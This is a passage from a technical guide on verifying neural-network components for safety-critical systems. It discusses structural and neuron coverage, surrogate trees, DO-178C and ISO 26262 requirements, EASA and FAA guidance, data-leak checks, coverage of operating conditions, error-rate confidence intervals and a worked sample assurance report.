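This kind of conversion is always possible for a standard ReLU network. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exactly equivalent tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for networks that choose the option with the highest score. The trees are usually oblique, meaning that a question can combine several features. The example network becomes:

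```
if x + y > 1:
    if x > y:   approve if 1.6x + 0.4y > 1.3, else reject
    else:       approve if x + y > 1.3, else reject
else:
    if x > y:   approve if x - y > 0.5, else reject
    else:       reject
```

The tree has seven leaves, one for each feasible path through the network, so the seven tests that missed the wrong weight also cover every leaf. Rewriting the network as a tree does make the fault easier to see, because someone who knows that the system should approve whenever *x* − *y* exceeds 0.3 could notice the 0.5 without running a test.

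This advantage disappears as the network grows. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that a related type of network with *M* neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* acknowledges that finding and storing all the regions is challenging.

A single tree that exactly reproduces a forest can also be large. Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten small trees into the smallest equivalent single trees. For a breast cancer dataset, the forests had 61 leaves on average, while the single trees had 890. The dataset contains 683 patients, so even using all of them as tests could not cover every leaf of a tree that size.

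Vidal and colleagues started with the shallowest trees equivalent to the forest and removed splits that had no training examples on one side. This reduced the trees to about 36 leaves, while accuracy on new patients fell only from 95.3% to 94.6%. But the smaller tree is no longer equivalent to the forest, so covering its leaves does not guarantee that the forest gives the same answers.

A small tree that imitates another model is called a surrogate. The tree that approves if *x* > 0.65 or *y* > 0.8 could serve as a surrogate for the example network. The two models agree on about 87% of inputs. Three tests cover the tree's leaves, and both models pass all three.

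| Network's answer | Tree's answer | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 82.25% |
| wrong | right | 2.5% |
| right | wrong | 10.25% |
| wrong | wrong | 5% |

If the tester used the tree's answers as the expected outputs, only about one disagreement in five would be a fault in the network. The comparison would also miss two-thirds of the network's errors, because the tree makes the same mistakes. The k-nearest-neighbours experiments used tree-derived labels as expected outputs. Durelli and colleagues call their tree a surrogate for the model under test, but their tool builds it from the dataset, not from the model's answers, so the tree and the model may agree less than the name suggests.

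A tester can still draw a limited conclusion from a surrogate. The network can be wrong only where the tree is wrong or where the two disagree:

share of network errors ≤ share of tree errors + share of disagreements

If a surrogate tree is wrong on 1% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 2%, the network is wrong on at most 3%. The tester can estimate the disagreement by running both models on unlabelled inputs. These inputs should come from the system's real use, since models that agree on ordinary photographs may disagree on altered ones. A poor surrogate provides little assurance. In the example, the upper limit on the network's error rate is 28%, although the actual rate is 7.5%.

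MLCheck, a tool that Durelli and colleagues describe, uses the surrogate only to suggest tests. It searches for inputs on which the surrogate violates a stated requirement, then runs the original model on them. If the original model also violates the requirement, the tester has found a real fault, however inaccurate the surrogate is. If the search finds no violation, the original model may still violate the requirement where it differs from the surrogate.

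## Reporting on a learned component when structural coverage is required

Some safety standards require engineers to report a coverage figure whether or not it suits their model. Current guidance for learned components mostly recommends other evidence, so a useful report has to separate the code, which testers can cover as usual, from the learned function, which needs different evidence.

### What the standards require

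DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, base their coverage requirements on the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C's levels run from Level A, for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, down to Level E. ISO 26262 orders its letters the other way, from ASIL A up to ASIL D, the strictest.

| Level | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | MC/DC |
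|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C Level A | required | required | required |
| DO-178C Level B | required | required | – |
| DO-178C Level C | required | – | – |
| DO-178C Levels D and E | – | – | – |
| ISO 26262 ASIL A | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
| ISO 26262 ASIL B | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended |
| ISO 26262 ASIL C | recommended | highly recommended | recommended |
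| ISO 26262 ASIL D | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

At Levels A to C, the tests must also exercise the passing of data and control between software components. ISO 26262 leaves more to developers' judgement, but they have to justify the combination of methods they choose.

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests ran. A gap in coverage can mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code is dead or deliberately inactive in this configuration. Engineers cannot close the gap with just any input that reaches the code, because each test needs a requirement behind it and an expected result. Most inputs that a tool generates to raise neuron coverage have neither.

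A neural network's inference code rarely has coverage gaps to investigate. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, write that structural coverage metrics "lose their discriminatory power" because a single test can reach 100%. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to certify such systems.

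### Guidance for learned components in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing rules. It published its second concept paper on AI in March 2024 and its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A third concept paper, released as a draft for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

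The 2024 concept paper calls for coverage of operating conditions instead of code. One of its expected means of compliance includes "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. In the September 2026 summary of its approach, EASA lists the evidence it expects for AI assurance. The list includes requirements, robustness testing, performance monitoring and representative data, but not structural coverage or neuron coverage.

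An international committee is writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would add a process for developing and checking learned models, and DO-178C would still apply to the software that runs them. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft by SAE International and EUROCAE, limits the first edition to supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and to Level C or below. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE, the European standards body, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so an applicant should check its status before relying on it.

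These limits remove much of the apparent conflict with DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept learned components at Levels A or B, the only levels where DO-178C requires branch coverage or MC/DC. At Level C the inference code needs statement coverage, which one input can provide, and at Level D it needs no structural coverage. The engineer's main problem is therefore that the network will meet the coverage requirement without providing any evidence that it behaves correctly.

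The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to approve a small neural network that performs a Level D function, recommending cruising altitudes to pilots. The company supplied a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results. In meetings with industry, the FAA has also asked for evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

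Guidance for road vehicles is less specific about coverage. According to SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800:2024 addresses AI safety at every stage from development to deployment. The SAE document is an information report with no mandatory requirements, so it can suggest methods but cannot determine what an assessor must accept.

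The international testing documents come closest to recognising neuron coverage. Technical report TR 29119-11 (ISO/IEC, 2020) has a clause on white-box testing of neural networks. It names neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage, and has a separate part on how effective the measures are. Because a technical report is informative, an engineer can cite it to define a measure but not to claim that the measure is required.

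In November 2025, ISO/IEC published TS 42119-2, a specification on applying its general software testing standards to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). The contents list of the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has one heading for "specialist test coverage measures", with about two pages beneath it, and does not include any neuron measure by name. A draft companion part covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation.

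### Code that testers can still cover

There is usually a good deal of ordinary code around the model. It reads, rescales and checks the inputs, runs the network, interprets the score and handles errors. All of it can have requirements, expected results and meaningful branches.

Suppose the approval system sends unusable applications to a person:

```
if x is missing or y is missing or x > 1 or y > 1:
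    send to a person
else:
    run the network
```

MC/DC needs five tests here, one with every condition false and one with each condition true on its own. All five can pass even if the programmer forgot to handle negative numbers. The input (0.5, −0.4) then reaches the network, turns on *h*₂ and is approved with a score of 0.54. A test based on the requirement that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 would find the mistake, which is why DO-178C starts with tests based on requirements.

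Missing values need separate tests. Many programs represent them as NaN, a special value for which every comparison is false, so in Python `max(0, total)` returns 0 when the total is NaN. If the check above failed to recognise a missing *x*, both neurons would appear to be off, and the system would reject the application without an error message.

Testers also need to compare the deployed network with the trained one. Developers often convert a model to a smaller number format so that it fits on the aircraft or vehicle computer. If the example network's weight of 0.6 were stored in steps of 1/8, it would become 0.625. The input (0.75, 0.25) would then score 0.3125 instead of 0.3, and the network would approve it instead of rejecting it. The approval happens to be correct, but the evidence collected for the trained network no longer describes the deployed one. Code coverage is identical before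 and after the conversion. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA expects developers to document such transformations and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour.

The libraries beneath the model are ordinary programs too, with branches for different data types, array shapes and processors, so coverage-guided fuzzing suits them well. A fuzzer generates calls to the library, keeps those that reach new branches, and alters them to reach more. Crashes are easy to detect, but many faults do not cause one, as with the bugs in inference engines. The tester can therefore also run each call on two processors or two libraries and investigate any difference larger than rounding would explain. If the deployed model uses only a few of a library's functions, high coverage of the whole library is unnecessary, and the report should give the coverage of those functions.

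### Keeping test data out of training

A training script never flies or drives, but it determines whether the accuracy figure can be trusted. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* puts the emphasis on whether the test data provide enough coverage and requires that they be separate from the learning data. Data-flow analysis can help check the separation:

```
1  balanced = copy each rare record until the classes are equal
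2  train, test = split balanced at random
3  model = fit(train)
4  report accuracy(model, test)
```

Every definition reaches its intended use, and one run covers every statement. The script is still wrong because line 1 copies records before line 2 separates them, so copies of the same record can end up in both the training and test sets. If the script makes ten copies of each rare record and puts 20% of the data in the test set, the chance that a tested copy has no duplicate in the training data is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. A model that memorises its examples would score nearly 100% on the rare class even if it got only 60% of new cases right.

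A static analysis can find this without running the script. It labels each variable with the records its value may depend on and carries the labels from definition to use. Converting an age from months to years uses one record at a time, so it is harmless. Copying records, choosing features or calculating an average can carry information between records. The analysis reports a leak if the result of such an operation on the test records can reach `fit`. In this script, the developer can fix the leak by splitting the data first and copying only the training records.

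Data-flow testing's central idea transfers to machine learning almost unchanged here, because the variables belong to a program that somebody wrote. But the analysis cannot detect that a raw file already contains the same person twice, or that two photographs come from the same second of video. The tester has to compare the records to find these cases.

### Covering the operating conditions

Once the test data are separate, the next question is whether they include the situations that the system will meet. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to measure this. They divide every input variable into ranges, list all combinations of ranges, and remove those that are impossible or not critical to safety:

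coverage = relevant combinations with at least one test / all relevant combinations

They tried it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables are the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 ranges respectively gives 55,296,000 combinations. Using only one range each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice reduced this to 192,000.

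Physics allowed a further cut. In these scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute, about 53 feet per second. With *t* seconds left, a near collision (within 100 feet vertically) is possible only if the current difference in altitude is at most

100 + 53.3 × *t* feet

With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. Stefani and colleagues removed combinations beyond this limit and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which left 76,416. Their existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. The size of a test set is a poor guide to its variety. The program also lists the missing combinations, and an engineer can turn each one into a new scenario.

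The exclusions need as much scrutiny as the coverage percentage. Stefani and colleagues write that the method keeps every safety-relevant combination, but most of the reduction came from merging the two variables, not from physical constraints. If the network gives bad advice only after one particular earlier instruction, a test suite could reach 100% coverage without trying that instruction. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, because a faulty system might tell a pilot who is safely descending below another aircraft to climb.

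The width of the ranges matters as well. In the example network, dividing *x* and *y* into tenths gives 100 cells. The learned network is wrong everywhere inside three of them, such as the cell with *x* from 0.6 to 0.7 and *y* from 0.2 to 0.3, so one test inside each of the 100 cells is certain to expose the wrong weight that full path coverage missed. Dividing into fifths gives 25 cells, and the network gets some inputs right in every one, so a suite could cover them all and pass. Finer cells are better but soon become too numerous to test, since ten ranges for each of five inputs make 100,000 cells.

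Stefani and colleagues themselves call coverage necessary but not sufficient, since one scenario in a cell shows only that someone tested that cell. A report can also give the number of tests and failures in each cell, which would identify the three bad cells above.

### Covering learned features

Photographs have no short list of variables to divide, and a grid over thousands of pixels would be useless. Byun and colleagues first use a separate learned encoder to summarise each image as *d* numbers, which ideally correspond to features such as slant or thickness. They divide each number's range into *k* sections that hold equal shares of the training data. Manifold combination coverage is the share of the possible combinations that the tests reach:

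MCC = combinations reached / *k*ᵈ

Two features with ten sections each give 100 combinations, but eight features give 100 million, so 10,000 tests could cover at most 0.01% of them. Many combinations may also be impossible. If two features always rose and fell together, images could cover only ten of the 100 combinations, and coverage could not exceed 10%.

The measure does not depend on the network under test, so retraining that network leaves the score unchanged if the encoder and sections stay the same. A decoder can also turn an uncovered combination back into an image for a person to judge. Byun and colleagues compared the measure with several neuron-based criteria on nine networks for digits, small photographs and driving. It was better at building test suites that resembled the expected inputs, with little loss in their ability to reveal failures. The results for all the criteria depended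 heavily on the data, network and settings.

An assessor should ask which images the encoder was trained on, because its features may not represent a group missing from those images. The list of operating conditions is the better place to catch such an omission, because people write it from their knowledge of the task.

### Accuracy and proof

Coverage of any kind says which inputs a tester tried, while a claim about correctness needs the results. If a network gets a share *p* of *n* independent test inputs wrong, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true error rate (the Wilson interval) is

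(*p* + *c*²/2*n* ± *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *c*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *c*²/*n*), where *c* = 1.96

For 71 errors in 1,000 tests, this gives an error rate between 5.7% and 8.9%. The inputs must come from the same mix as in real use, and 1,000 successive frames from one video provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests. Small groups need their own figures. If the network is right on all 40 examples of a rare group, its error rate there could still be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence.

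Testing requires a large sample when failures must be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 100,000 fails, a tester needs about 300,000 independent tests with no failures. For a small network, a proof can sometimes replace these tests if someone can state the requirement as a formula.

The example network might be required to reject every application with *x* of 0.3 or less. For a fixed *x*, the score is a sum of two ReLU outputs and is convex in *y*, so its maximum is at *y* = 0 or *y* = 1. The scores there are 0.6*x* and *x*. The score therefore never exceeds *x*, and when *x* is at most 0.3 it cannot exceed the threshold of 0.3. This proves the requirement for infinitely many inputs without running any tests.

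A proof about the formula may not hold for the program. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.3 + 1 − 1 gives 0.30000000000000004, so code that computes *h*₁ in that order approves the input (0.3, 1). A boundary test on the deployed code would reveal this.

A second requirement might be to approve whenever *x* − *y* exceeds 0.3. The attempt to prove it fails and produces a counterexample such as (0.6, 0.2), which exposes the fault that path, data-flow and MC/DC coverage all missed. The proof attempt found the fault because the requirement includes the correct threshold.

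### A sample report

Suppose the developer of the example network must report branch coverage and show that the system decides wrongly on at most 5% of applications. The developer tests the system on 1,000 applications drawn at random from the expected mix, which here is spread evenly over the square, and uses the right rule to determine the correct decision for each.

| Evidence | Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
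|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage of input checks and fallback code | 100%, all tests passed | each branch gave the required result at least once | requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Branch coverage of inference code | 100% after two tests | every branch of the code runs | whether the weights are right |
| Deployed network compared with trained network | same answer on all 1,000 inputs | the conversion changed none of these answers | other inputs, especially near the border |
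| Neuron coverage, threshold 0, both hidden neurons | 100% | each neuron was on at least once | whether the answers are right |
| Data-flow analysis and search for duplicates | no leak or shared record found | no known leak inflated the accuracy | near-duplicates that the search missed |
| Operating conditions, *x* and *y* in tenths | 100 of 100 cells, all tests failed in three cells | the tests reached every cell, and the failures cluster | untested inputs within the other cells |
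| Error rate on the test set | 7.1%, interval 5.7% to 8.9% | the network misses the 5% limit | the rate for a different mix of applications |
| Proof that *x* ≤ 0.3 leads to rejection | proved for the formula | the learned weights meet this requirement | rounding, which makes the code approve (0.3, 1) |
| Proof that *x* − *y* > 0.3 leads to approval | disproved by (0.6, 0.2) | the network violates this requirement | how often it does so |

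The developer should list the coverage figures for the code subject to structural coverage and state beside them that they do not measure whether the learned weights are correct. The developer can include neuron coverage as supplementary information, with the activation threshold and the choice of neurons, but should not mark any requirement as met because of it.

This system is not fit for release, because even the lower end of the error interval is above the limit. An assessor who looked only at the structural rows could miss this, since they would see four results of 100% if the operating conditions were included. The developer can use the failing cells to decide where to collect more training data or look for a wrong weight.

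After retraining, the tests of the input checks remain valid if that code has not changed. The developer has to repeat the neuron measurements, the accuracy test, both proofs and the comparison with the deployed network. If the developer used the 71 failures to guide the correction, the same 1,000 applications no longer provide an independent estimate of the error rate, and the developer needs a new sample for the next report.
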